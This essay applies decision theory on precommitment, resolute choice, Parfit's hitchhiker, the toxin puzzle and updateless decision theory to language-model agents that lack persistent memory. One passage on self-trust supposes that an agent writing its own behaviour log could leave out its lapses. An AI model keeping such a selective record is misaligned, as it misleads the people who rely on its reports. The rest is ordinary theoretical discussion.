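# Precommitment and Dynamic Consistency in Language-Model Agents Without Persistent Memory

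## What is a commitment, and what does a language model carry from one call to the next?

Precommitment is a step an agent takes now to fix or constrain its own later choice. A saver precommits by putting money in an account that charges for early withdrawal, and a buyer does so by signing a contract with a penalty clause. People take such steps when they doubt that they will stick to a plan. They lack dynamic consistency, which an agent has when the plan that looks best at the start still looks best at each later point it reaches. Economists worked out both ideas in the 1950s, and philosophers have argued ever since about what a rational agent should do when its later judgment conflicts with its plan.

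Language-model agents pose the problem in an unusual form. A language model is a neural network that continues text. An agent adds software that gives the model a text, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (searching, editing a file, making a payment) and returns the results. A call is one run of the model on an input text, known as the context. Each call starts from its context and the same weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and changes nothing inside the model.

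A language model without persistent memory can be interpreted in two opposite ways. In the first, its weights already determine a response to every possible context, so it resembles an agent that chose its whole plan in advance and will follow it whatever it observes. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. In the second, each call is a new decision based on its context, and nothing binds it to what an earlier call decided.

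### Strotz and Schelling

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of goods over a period of time and is free to reconsider at later dates. He concluded that the person will generally not follow the plan that looked best on the first day, even when their tastes and means turn out exactly as expected.

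The cause lies in how the person weighs the future. Seen from the present date τ, a path of consumption C has the value

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

where u is the satisfaction that consumption gives at date t, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far t lies from today. Strotz's illustration was a glass of champagne on 26 September. If he values it because that day is his birthday, its weight stays the same as the day approaches. If he gives it less weight merely because it is far off, the weight will probably rise as the day draws near. As time passes the whole λ curve slides forward, and two future dates can trade places in importance. Strotz showed that the original plan is safe from this in exactly one case, λ(t) = k^t, which is discounting at a constant rate. Moving the present forward then multiplies every remaining weight by the same number and leaves the ranking of plans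 alone.

People do not seem to discount that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) draws on psychological experiments which suggest that humans and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward from a distance but switch to a smaller, sooner one when it comes close. A common model of this is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward A at a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now. Take k = 1 and a choice between $60 on day 10 and $100 on day 12. On day 0 the $60 is worth 60/11, or $5.45, and the $100 is worth 100/13, or $7.69, so the agent plans to wait. On day 8 both are worth $20. On day 10 the $60 is worth its full $60 and the $100 only $33.33, so the agent takes the $60, although it has learned nothing new and the rewards have not changed. An agent that instead multiplied by 0.9 for each day of delay would value the $100 at 35 per cent more than the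 $60 on both day 0 and day 10.

Strotz saw two sensible courses for someone who expects such a reversal. One is precommitment, which means closing off the tempting option or attaching a penalty to it. He did this himself when he chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to discard every plan that one would not carry through and choose the best of the rest. He thought people precommit less than his theory would suggest because the future is uncertain and they will pay to keep their options open.

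Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, was interested instead in the power over other people that comes from binding oneself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and that he then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples of it.

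Schelling's simplest case is the sale of a house. The buyer wants to pay $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows this, so announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little. The buyer could instead make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would really refuse to go higher. The seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if it is irrevocable and the seller sees it. Even then, Schelling pointed out, the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer.

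Schelling's buyer has the same preferences throughout, but a firm stand helps him only while the seller is deciding. Once the seller has refused, the buyer would do better to raise his offer, and a seller who foresees this will not believe his threat to hold firm. So an agent can want to restrict its later choices even if its preferences never change.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

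Theorists classify agents by how they respond to a change of mind they could foresee. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses, is Ulysses on his way home past the island of the Sirens. Before he sails, he most wants to hear the song unbound and continue to Ithaca. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, with some humiliation. His last choice is to stay on the island for good, but he knows he will want to stay once he hears the singing.

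A naive chooser plans as if every path through the problem were available to him. Naive Ulysses sails unbound, intending to listen to the Sirens and move on, but he never leaves. He may have all the information he needs about his future preferences, but he doesn't use it when he plans.

Sophisticated choosers work backwards from the last decision. They predict what they will want at that point, rule out the plans that depend on their wanting something else, and choose from the rest. A sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him up, which is his second choice. This is Strotz's consistent planning with a precommitment device among the options.

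A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looked best at the outset and follows it because it is the plan. Ulysses is a poor illustration because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that his change in attitudes rules out. Defenders of resolute choice, including the philosophers Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman, hold that adopting a plan can make it rational to carry it out even when the plan has changed none of the payoffs. A natural objection is that it makes little sense to choose against one's own all-things-considered preference, and that an agent who cares about keeping to plans should count that among its preferences.

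The three types behave differently, whether or not the objection holds. Suppose each discounts hyperbolically and can choose between $60 on day 10 and $100 on day 12. The naive chooser intends to wait for the $100 but takes the $60 when day 10 comes. The sophisticated chooser will pay up to about $2.24 on day 0 for a lock that removes the $60 option, because on that day the $100 is worth $7.69 to them and the $60 is worth $5.45. The resolute chooser waits without buying a lock.

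### A call is a draw from a distribution

Which of these a language model resembles depends partly on what happens in a call. The software splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From these the weights compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete. The probability of a whole output y in a context c is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

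P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) · P(y₂ | c, y₁) · P(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) · …

The weights, context and sampling settings together determine this distribution. The weights and sampling settings therefore define what decision theorists call a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible context.

A fixed distribution over actions does not guarantee the same action every time. Suppose that in some context the model pays a debt with probability 0.9. If the same weights are run repeatedly on the same text, the model will fail to pay in about one run in ten. The chance that it pays on all of ten independent occasions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An operator can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable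 token, so identical texts yield identical answers apart from occasional differences due to rounding in the hardware. But adding even one sentence to the text creates a different context with its own distribution. If a model outputs yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, the cause may be a changed context or chance, and it can't be determined from those two outputs alone.

### What passes between calls

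A call does not change the network, so an earlier decision can reach a later call only by a route outside that call. There are four main routes.

| Carrier | How a decision gets in | How it can drop out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Developers train the model on text that contains or rewards it | Further training, or a switch to another model |
| Transcript | The software adds each output to the context of the next call | The session ends, or the software cuts or summarises a long transcript |
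| Stored notes | The agent writes to a file or database, and the software puts the text into later contexts | The agent never wrote it down, the search misses it, or someone edits it |
| Scheduled tasks | The agent registers an instruction and a time, and the software starts a call with that instruction in the context | Someone cancels the task, or the instruction leaves out the reason for it |

A model's weights carry its tendencies into every call, but a call cannot change the weights, so they hold no record of a decision the agent made in an earlier call. Even a model with a strong trained tendency to keep promises cannot apply it to an earlier promise that its context does not mention.

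Transcripts can also be incomplete. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some deployments remove this reasoning from the transcript before the next call. A resolution that appeared only in the reasoning is then lost, although the conversation looks complete. The agent's actions also have effects outside the transcript, such as a sent payment or a signed contract. These can limit what later calls can do even if they appear in no later context.

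Whether a model lacks memory therefore depends on how it is deployed. The same weights can serve a programming interface where every request starts with no record of earlier ones, and an assistant that reads its own notes at the start of each session. Many agents in 2026 have persistent memory, which means that the surrounding software stores information from earlier calls or sessions and puts it back into the context. One-off requests, fresh sessions and copies of a model working in parallel still lack a common record. Even when a note records that an earlier call decided to wait for the $100, a later call may still take the $60.

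### Parfit's hitchhiker as two calls

A thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit combines these ideas. The LessWrong Wiki's *Parfit's hitchhiker* reproduces the best-known wording, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A perfectly selfish driver who is superb at reading faces stops and offers a lift into town if the traveller will withdraw $100 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The traveller is just as selfish and sees that, once in town, there will be no motive to pay. The traveller says yes, but the driver sees the lie and leaves. The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes the general problem as one in which an agent must make a later sacrifice to get an earlier benefit.

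Two leading accounts of rational choice fail here. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. On the Alignment Forum's analysis, an agent that follows it knows that once it is safe in the city, it will reason that refusing to pay cannot put it back in the desert. It will therefore refuse, so it cannot honestly say that it will pay, and it dies. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it. It also fails, because for an agent already in the city, paying is no further evidence of rescue.

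A traveller who would refuse to pay does worse on average even if the driver's predictions are only slightly better than chance. If the driver reads the traveller correctly with probability q, and the traveller values their life at $1,000,000, then someone who would pay can expect q × $999,900 and someone who would refuse can expect (1 − q) × $1,000,000. The payer does better when q is above about 0.50003.

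A language-model agent in the traveller's place makes its two decisions in separate calls. The first call has the desert and the offer in its context, and the agent promises to pay or declines to promise. The second call has the town and the request for $100 in its context, and the agent pays or refuses. The driver has a copy of the model and can try out the second call beforehand instead of reading a face.

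Suppose first that the software keeps the transcript, so that the second context includes the rescue and the promise. The driver has good reason to offer the lift if trial runs end in payment 95 times in 100, but leaves if they end in payment only 5 times in 100, however warmly the promise is worded. The wording can still affect payment because it becomes part of the second context. If training has given the model a tendency to honour promises in its own transcript, writing one down raises the probability of payment. If the model refuses in this version, it does so with all the facts in its context, and it can use the traveller's old reasoning ("I am in town already") in the second call too.

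Now suppose the software clears the transcript on arrival. The second context then contains only a town, a cash machine and a stranger who asks for $100. Any passer-by could send the same text, and the policy assigns one probability of payment to that text, whoever sent it. To keep its promise, the agent would therefore have to pay everyone who sends it. If a rescue is worth $1,000,000 and each request costs $100, adopting this policy in advance is worthwhile only if at least one request in 10,000 comes from a real rescuer. The driver could mention the promise, but so could any passer-by. To pay only the rescuer, the agent needs a record in the second context that a stranger could not have made up.

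### Three sources of inconsistency

The cases so far go wrong for different reasons. Changing course in response to new information, however, is consistent as long as the plan allowed for that information. For example, someone who planned to walk if it stayed dry and take the bus if it rained is still following the plan when they take the bus in the rain.

Strotz's problem and Ulysses' both arise from changing preferences. The agent comes to rank the same outcomes differently, even though it remembers everything and nobody is trying to predict it. A persuasive message or a new instruction about its role can likewise change which outcome a language model's outputs favour, because the outputs depend on the context even when the weights are fixed. This change may or may not resemble human impatience, and hyperbolic discounting is only one way for a ranking to shift.

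Schelling's buyer and the hitchhiker with a full transcript have steady preferences and good memories. They still face a problem, because what they get depends on what someone else predicts they will do. By the time they act, the prediction has already had its effect, and doing what was predicted only leaves them worse off.

With forgetting, the later call would carry out the plan but lacks the facts it needs to do so. Decision theorists say an agent has imperfect recall when it cannot tell apart situations that its own earlier observations or actions would have distinguished. The hitchhiker with the cleared transcript has imperfect recall in addition to the difficulty about prediction.

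It matters which of these problems an agent has, because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A stored note helps an agent that forgets its promise, but not a hitchhiker who remembers the promise and sees no reason to keep it. A lock on a savings account works even if nobody else knows about it, whereas Schelling's buyer would have gained nothing from a secret bet.

### Unable to commit, or committed and then failing

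Being unable to commit is also different from making a commitment and failing to keep it. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both want the promise to be binding, but they may find no way to make it so. Schelling suggested that a prisoner with a guilty secret might confess it to give the kidnapper leverage over him. Without something like that, the prisoner stays locked up even though nobody has broken a promise. By contrast, a man who pledges $500 that he will stop smoking, then smokes and forfeits the money, did make a commitment, but it was too weak to stop him.

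A model that outputs "I will pay" may or may not be committed to paying. The output alone is cheap talk, an announcement that has no direct effect on payoffs and does not constrain what the speaker does next. Whether there is a commitment depends on what the same weights would produce in the contexts that could follow. If payment is improbable in all of them, the agent was unable to commit, and the promise was false when the first call wrote it. If payment is probable wherever the promise appears, but the software deletes the promise, the agent had a commitment that depended on a carrier, the text of the promise, and the carrier failed. If the promise arrives intact and the model refuses in one run out of twenty, the agent has a commitment of limited strength. Schelling also treated strength as a matter of degree when he remarked of human bargainers that neither side is entirely clear how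 strong a commitment is. One broken promise in a log is consistent with all three cases, so an experimenter has to run the second call many times, with and without the promise in the context, to tell them apart.

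## Is it rational to keep to a plan that no longer looks best?

A hitchhiker who remembers promising to pay for a ride can still refuse on reaching town, on the grounds that paying now gains nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason, because they disagree about whether an agent who adopted a worthwhile plan has a reason to carry it out once doing so is no longer worthwhile.

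### Looking only ahead

The economist Peter Hammond thought it does not. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, drew a series of choices as a tree. At some nodes the agent picks a branch, at others chance does, and every path ends in a consequence. A behaviour norm β(T, n) lists the acceptable actions at decision node n of tree T. Cutting the tree just before n leaves a smaller tree, T(n), and Hammond required the norm to give the same answer in both:

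β(T(n), n′) = β(T, n′) for every decision node n′ in T(n)

He regarded this as almost a tautology, because an agent at n faces only what lies beyond n. If an earlier plan recommended something else at n, that recommendation "really carries no force".

Hammond added a requirement he called consequentialism. If two trees offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent must choose the same outcomes in both, however the branches are arranged. He showed that a norm which meets both requirements in every finite tree must follow a complete and consistent ranking of risky prospects. With a further assumption of continuity, the agent must maximise expected utility. He argued that agents that follow the main rival theories risk revising their plans when nothing unforeseen has happened, much as Strotz's planner does.

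Hammond did allow for promises in one way. If the agent remembers an earlier resolution and the resolution matters ethically, he thought the description of the consequences should include the resolution and whether the agent honoured it. Someone who counts a broken promise as part of a bad outcome can then consider only future consequences and still keep the promise. Hammond accepted that consequentialism becomes true by definition if one adds enough to the consequences, and he preferred to argue about what belongs among them. But this doesn't help an agent that doesn't care whether it kept its word, such as the selfish hitchhiker.

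### The plan as a reason

Edward McClennen's resolute choosers break Hammond's rule about subtrees. In the earlier choice between $60 on day 10 and $100 on day 12, a resolute agent takes the $100 whether it must decide once and for all on day 0 or can reconsider on day 10. It therefore gets the same result from both trees, as Hammond's consequentialism requires at the first choice point. McClennen analysed this requirement in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). But on day 10 the resolute agent acts differently from an agent whose problem began that morning, which breaks the subtree rule.

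McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, constitutions, and the ethics of rules*, complained that the standard theory lets people treat a rule only as a maxim, never as a real constraint, so they must settle for second best even when binding rules would benefit them all. According to Adrian Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to a plan only if they can defend it both when planning and when choosing. They defend it on the grounds that coordinating over time saves resources they value at both points.

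Bermúdez (2010) objected that resolute choice cannot guide action from the perspective that makes it look compelling. Someone looking at the whole decision tree can see that resolute agents end up richer, but the agent on day 10 has to act from its position in the tree on that day.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, tried to address this difficulty by changing what counts as good deliberation. In a story he adapted from Hume, one farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested both crops together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once he has had his neighbour's help, returning it would take work and gain him nothing. If he decides by future consequences alone, he will not return it. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and knows this, so he doesn't help, and both harvest alone.

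Gauthier concluded that the farmer reasons wrongly, because choosing each act by its future effects defeats his aim of making his life go as well as possible. He held that a way of deliberating should be judged by the offers it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to. He proposed that an agent should honour an assurance if, when the time comes, it expects to do better by honouring it than it would have done by giving no assurance. The farmer should therefore help. Someone who rashly promised to meet a friend come what may can stay away if the meeting would ruin his preparation for a vital interview. A buyer who offered $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50 must still pay $100 if the thing is worth that much to him, because he is no worse off than if he had made no deal.

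Threats fail the same test. Suppose the first farmer has threatened to let a lane that both farmers use decay if his neighbour stops helping to maintain it, and the neighbour stops. Carrying out the threat would leave him without a usable lane, whereas if he had never made it, he would be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers. Carrying it out is therefore irrational, and since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the threat. Similarly, resolve would not keep Schelling's house buyer from raising his offer, so he still needs his bet.

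Parfit (2001) attacked an earlier version of this view, on which it was rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire. In his example, a man makes himself ignore all threats because nothing else will save him from being enslaved by a blackmailer. In a momentary lapse, the blackmailer threatens to blow them both up unless the man gives him a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later held that whether it is rational to act on a disposition depends on whether one has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. On the revised view, the man can rationally hand over the coconut, but an agent must check how things turned out before it knows whether its commitment still holds.

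### The toxin puzzle

Gauthier assumes that an agent can give a sincere assurance only if it expects to have sufficient reason to honour it. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) isolates this link between intending and acting with a thought experiment. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but has no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind.

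| | You drink | You do not drink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You intended to at midnight | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 |
| You did not intend to | A day's illness | Nothing gained or lost |

You would rather be ill with the million than well without it. Yet whether or not you get the money, you are better off not drinking. You cannot get the money by planning to form the intention, collect the million and then leave the vial alone, because if that is your plan at midnight, you do not intend to drink. At most, you intend to form that intention. Resolving to go through with it fails too, because you know at midnight that by the afternoon the money will either be in the account or not, and drinking cannot change that.

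Kavka ruled out other ways of forming the intention to drink. The contract forbids you to hire a hitman who will kill you if you don't drink, sign a penalty agreement, have a hypnotist implant the intention, or make yourself forget the facts. You also have no evidence from earlier contestants that only those who drink get paid. All you can do is tell yourself that you will drink the toxin.

Kavka concluded that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than an inner performance or an order one gives oneself. In his toxin puzzle, the million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. People therefore cannot intend whatever they want, just as they cannot believe whatever they want.

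Gauthier agreed that a rational person can form the intention to drink the toxin only if drinking it will not be irrational when the time comes, but he thought this condition was met. He imagined you spending the night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. If the donor accepted this as proof of intent, a million dollars would be well worth the miserable night and the illness. Making up your mind to drink achieves the same thing without the bad night, so he thought that must be rational as well. His opponents can grant that it is rational to make up your mind, if you can, and still deny that it is rational to drink. The couch example does not settle this, since a person strapped down has no decision left to make in the morning.

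### Intentions that settle a question

The toxin puzzle is unusual because the intention is rewarded whether or not the person acts on it. Most intentions are useful because they lead to action, and Michael Bratman built his account on these. In *Rational Planning Agency* he describes plans as settling practical questions about the future. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston next week stops asking whether to go and starts asking how to get to the airport. The plan also rules out other options, such as dinner at home that evening. People have limited time and attention, and others rely on what they have arranged, so a plan they reconsidered every hour would be of little use.

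In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) asked how far the usefulness of stable plans supports willpower. Suppose you have a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner because you want to work afterwards. Halfway through, you briefly value having a second glass, just this once, more than refraining. If you don't reconsider the policy, the usefulness of stable plans can justify keeping to it. If you do reconsider, Bratman thought there should still be a presumption in favour of the policy, but that your present evaluation would normally override it. Keeping to the policy in such cases would be what he called policy worship.

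Bratman argued that anticipated regret can give you a reason to keep to a plan. If you planned to have only one glass of wine but now want a second, you know that you will later be sorry if you drink it and glad if you don't. People who make plans normally identify with how they will see things later, which undercuts their present preference for more wine. The same reasoning seems to favour not drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle, since someone who already has the million for intending to drink it has little to regret if they avoid the illness. Gauthier noted that he and Bratman disagreed about the puzzle.

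The philosopher Richard Holton put more weight on not reconsidering. He described a resolution as an intention that a person forms to withstand desires they expect to have later. Temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their appetite, so a diner who reconsiders a resolution may sincerely conclude that tonight is an exception. On Holton's account, weakness of will is being too ready to revise resolutions, and a habit of not reconsidering them can be reasonable. But the same habit can also keep a person committed to a bad resolution.

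### One time slice at a time

Brian Hedden's view leaves much less room for earlier plans. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), he argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between one person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. On his view, what you ought to believe or intend now does not depend directly on what you believed or intended before, and you should treat your beliefs about your own past attitudes as you would treat your beliefs about anyone else's. He argues partly from puzzle cases in which it is unclear whether a later person is the same as an earlier one, and partly from the idea that what is rational for you depends on what is available to you from your own perspective. Sarah Moss has defended a similar position.

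Past decisions can still matter indirectly. Yesterday's choice may be good evidence about what to do now if you knew more yesterday, and other people may have acted on it. But according to time-slice rationality, the fact that you made a decision is not itself a reason to keep to it. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, draws on Hedden to question both updateless decision theory and the idea that rationality requires dynamic consistency.

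Critics have looked for norms that an agent cannot satisfy at a single moment. Podgorski (2016) pointed to reasoning, which takes time and which people judge as rational or irrational. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, found Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allowed that there might be requirements on processes such as reasoning, if they derive from more basic requirements that apply at single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes another candidate, a norm to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Someone who decides to visit Boston but never gets round to booking a ticket seems to have made a mistake, although it is hard to identify the moment they made it.

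### A later call that reads an old promise

These philosophers wrote about people, so any implications for language models are inferences. Gauthier's harvest example can be restated with two model calls. Suppose an agent that maintains software for one firm asks another firm's agent to review its code on Monday, and promises a review in return on Thursday. The other agent reviews the code. The firms will have no further dealings. On Thursday, the first agent runs in a new call, with the promise in its context and instructions to serve its own firm.

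On Hammond's view, the call should consider only the consequences of Thursday's options. The review uses computing time and brings the firm nothing, so the call should skip it. That changes if a broken promise counts as a bad outcome under the model's instructions or the values instilled by training. Developers could therefore get a model that considers only future consequences to keep its promises, by instructing or training it to treat breaking them as bad.

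On Gauthier's view, Thursday's call should do the review, because the firm is better off than if Monday's call had promised nothing. But Thursday's call can make that comparison only if its context shows what the promise achieved. A note that reads "review their code on Thursday" is not enough, and would also have to record that the other agent did its review because of the promise. If the context contains no trace of the promise, Gauthier's advice becomes the same as Hammond's. Gauthier's procedure starts with the agent looking for a past act that restricts its present choice, and an agent that finds none should do whatever is best from now on.

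For Bratman and Holton, much depends on whether the call treats the matter as settled. A model computes every output afresh, but it can read "decided: review on Thursday" and open the files without reconsidering the decision. Bratman's practical reasons for stability apply fairly well here, since computing time is limited and other agents arrange their work around what this one has announced. His appeal to regret applies less well, because the Thursday call will be over before anyone could regret its decision. Any regret would have to be the firm's or a later call's.

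Time-slice rationality fits a model without memory more naturally than it fits a person, because a call inherits only text from earlier calls. The Thursday call should treat Monday's note as it would treat a note from a different model. It may learn from the note, but the fact that the same weights produced it is no extra reason to comply. But Podgorski's worry recurs on a smaller scale. If the relevant slice is the writing of a single token, a model that gave its earlier steps no standing could hardly finish an argument.

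The toxin puzzle changes more than the others. A billionaire with a copy of the model could run the afternoon call a hundred times in advance and measure how often the model drinks the toxin. He would have no separate intention to detect, and a model that passed the test would very probably drink in the real call. If he instead scanned the network's internal activity during the midnight call, he might find something that looks like an intention, but that activity stops when the call ends, and the afternoon call receives only text. If an intention is a disposition to act, as Kavka held, the relevant disposition lies in how the weights respond to the afternoon's context. The midnight call can affect that disposition only through what it adds to the context.

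### Trusting one's later self

Kavka mentioned in passing that a promise to oneself would help someone who takes pride in never releasing himself from one. A more ordinary reason to keep such promises is that someone who breaks one today has less reason to believe the next. This reason satisfies even Hammond's requirement to look ahead.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower as a bargain between a person's successive selves, according to *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an essay from an AI safety research programme. The selves enforce the bargain by predicting their own behaviour. A person who has resisted temptation so far can expect to resist it again, and would lose that confidence by giving in. A person with a history of lapses expects another one and stops making commitments.

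The earlier discounting formula, A/(1 + D), shows how this can change a choice. Suppose that every week an agent can take $60 at once or $100 a day later. Taken alone, today's choice is between $60 and $50, so it takes the $60. Now suppose it expects to do the same in each of the next six weeks as it does today. It then compares two series:

60 + 60/8 + 60/15 + … + 60/43 = $79.36

100/2 + 100/9 + 100/16 + … + 100/44 = $80.02

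Waiting is now the better choice, although the agent is as impatient as before. If today's choice set the pattern for only the next five weeks, the $60 would still be better. Whether the agent waits therefore depends on how much of its later behaviour it believes will follow today's choice.

Economists and philosophers have since modelled how such a belief could form. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2004) studied when an agent can learn to trust its own ability to make commitments. In their model, people remember what they did better than how strongly they were tempted, so they judge their willpower by their record, and a lapse becomes a precedent. De Font-Reaulx (2025) split the agent into a "day" self that makes commitments and a "night" self that has to carry them out. Because the game repeats, the night self has an incentive to comply in order to build a reputation. As noted in the essay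 on self-distrust, the model treats the selves as the same two players in every round, although each round is supposed to be a different day.

Self-prediction can also trap an agent in a worse pattern of behaviour. The essay describes Dean, who stays up late because he doubts that he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early tonight. It then sets up a game in which each momentary version of an agent sees the history so far, shares the same overall goal as the rest, and does what is best given how it expects its successors to behave. In a simple game with the same structure, the agent picks 0, 1 or 2 each day and scores that many points, and each day's points count for 0.9 times the previous day's. Every version picks 1 as long as all the earlier ones did, but after any other choice they all pick 0 from then on. A version therefore expects a total of 2 points if it picks 2, and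 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, if it picks 1. So it picks 1, and its beliefs about its successors are correct, but an agent that always picked 2 would have scored 20.

The essay acknowledges that the trap has a weak point. If one version did pick 2, its successors would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, so game theorists would say the threat is not credible.

### Reputation without a record

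Both the useful bargain and the trap depend on later selves knowing what earlier ones did, so we can again infer that neither arises in a model with no record of its conduct. In the weekly example, no later call would find out whether today's call waited, so today's choice cannot set a precedent and the agent is back to comparing $60 with $50. In the points game, no version could tell whether an earlier one had departed from the rule, so none could punish it. Each would do best to pick 2, and the agent would score its 20 points.

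A model might still have grounds for trusting itself. If its developers tested it on a thousand promises, found that it kept 960, and put that figure in its context, it would be reasonable for the model to make a promise. But breaking that promise would not change the 96 per cent figure, so the figure would give the model no incentive to keep it. A person's memory of past conduct gives them both confidence that they will keep a promise and an incentive to do so.

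A log of the agent's own behaviour could restore the incentive to keep to a plan if the agent read and relied on it in later calls. The log would have to include lapses, which an agent that writes its own log can leave out. Customers and other agents may also keep records, but these give the agent a reason to keep its word in a given call only if it knows about them and cares what happens to the firm after that call.

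The essay on self-distrust suggests that people often manage without any such calculation. A recovering alcoholic comes to see sobriety as part of who she is, and she expects her later selves to respect it too. She does not usually stay sober by working out how one drink would affect her predictions about herself. The essay offers this explanation as a conjecture, with no theorem yet to support it. If the idea applies to language models, training could put a self-description such as "I keep my promises" into the weights, making it available in every call without a log. The model could then trust later calls to keep any promise in their context, even with no record of how earlier calls behaved.

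## Do fixed weights make a model updateless?

If training can put a tendency to keep promises into a model's weights, it can also put the model's responses to every other situation there. A model with fixed weights can therefore look updateless, as though it had chosen its whole plan in advance. How far the resemblance goes depends on what updateless decision theory requires.

### Choosing a policy or choosing an act

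In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives a string X, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. Wei Dai treated the world as a program that runs S as a subroutine. If S returns Y on input X, it does so everywhere the program runs S on X, including inside any simulation that someone uses to predict the AI. So S should work out how all the worlds it cares about depend on its answer to X, and return the answer that makes them go best overall.

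Most decision theories would have S update first by discarding the worlds that X has ruled out, but Wei Dai left this step out. S still counts every world that depends on its answer to X, even when X shows that the AI is in a different one, and can ignore the rest.

Wei Dai later revised the theory so that an agent chooses a whole policy instead of one answer at a time. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it choose $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulated copy that saw the other side of the coin chooses differently. An agent that considers only its answer to heads might expect to choose $10 on tails, and so choose $10 to match. An agent that compares whole policies sees that it should choose $20 in both cases.

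McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the revised version formally. Before it looks at any input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is one way the worlds could turn out, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. The algorithm finds the best mapping, f\*, and returns f\*(X) when X arrives.

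In more familiar notation, with P(w) for the prior probability of world w, π for a policy, o for an observation and a for an act, the two rules are:

Updateless: choose the π that maximises Σ P(w) · U(w, π), then do π(o) when o arrives.

Updateful: when o arrives, choose the a that maximises Σ P(w | o) · U(w, a).

Causal and evidential decision theory differ on how the act should affect the probabilities, but in their usual forms both start from the agent's beliefs after it observes o.

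### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example of a conflict between the two rules. Omega, an imaginary being that is completely honest and can predict what people would do, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You had not heard of the game before, and you will never meet Omega again.

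| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay after tails | Gain $10,000 | Lose $100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. After tails, the probability of heads is zero, so an updateful agent counts only the $100 loss and refuses. Unlike Parfit's hitchhiker, who is rescued in the same world where he pays the driver, the person who pays here gets nothing in return. Nesov pointed out that someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused, but you learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

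People who commented on Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay after tails. One asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega told them they would have received $10,000 had they been willing to pay after tails. They would then wish they were the sort of person who pays, which means paying when tails comes up. Another replied that the coin has already landed and there is no second round. One side is evaluating a disposition and the other an act, as in the dispute over Gauthier's farmer.

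The conflict can arise even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If it predicts correctly with probability q, someone who would pay can expect 5,000q − 50 dollars, and someone who would refuse can expect 5,000(1 − q) dollars. The payer's expected amount is higher when q is above 0.505.

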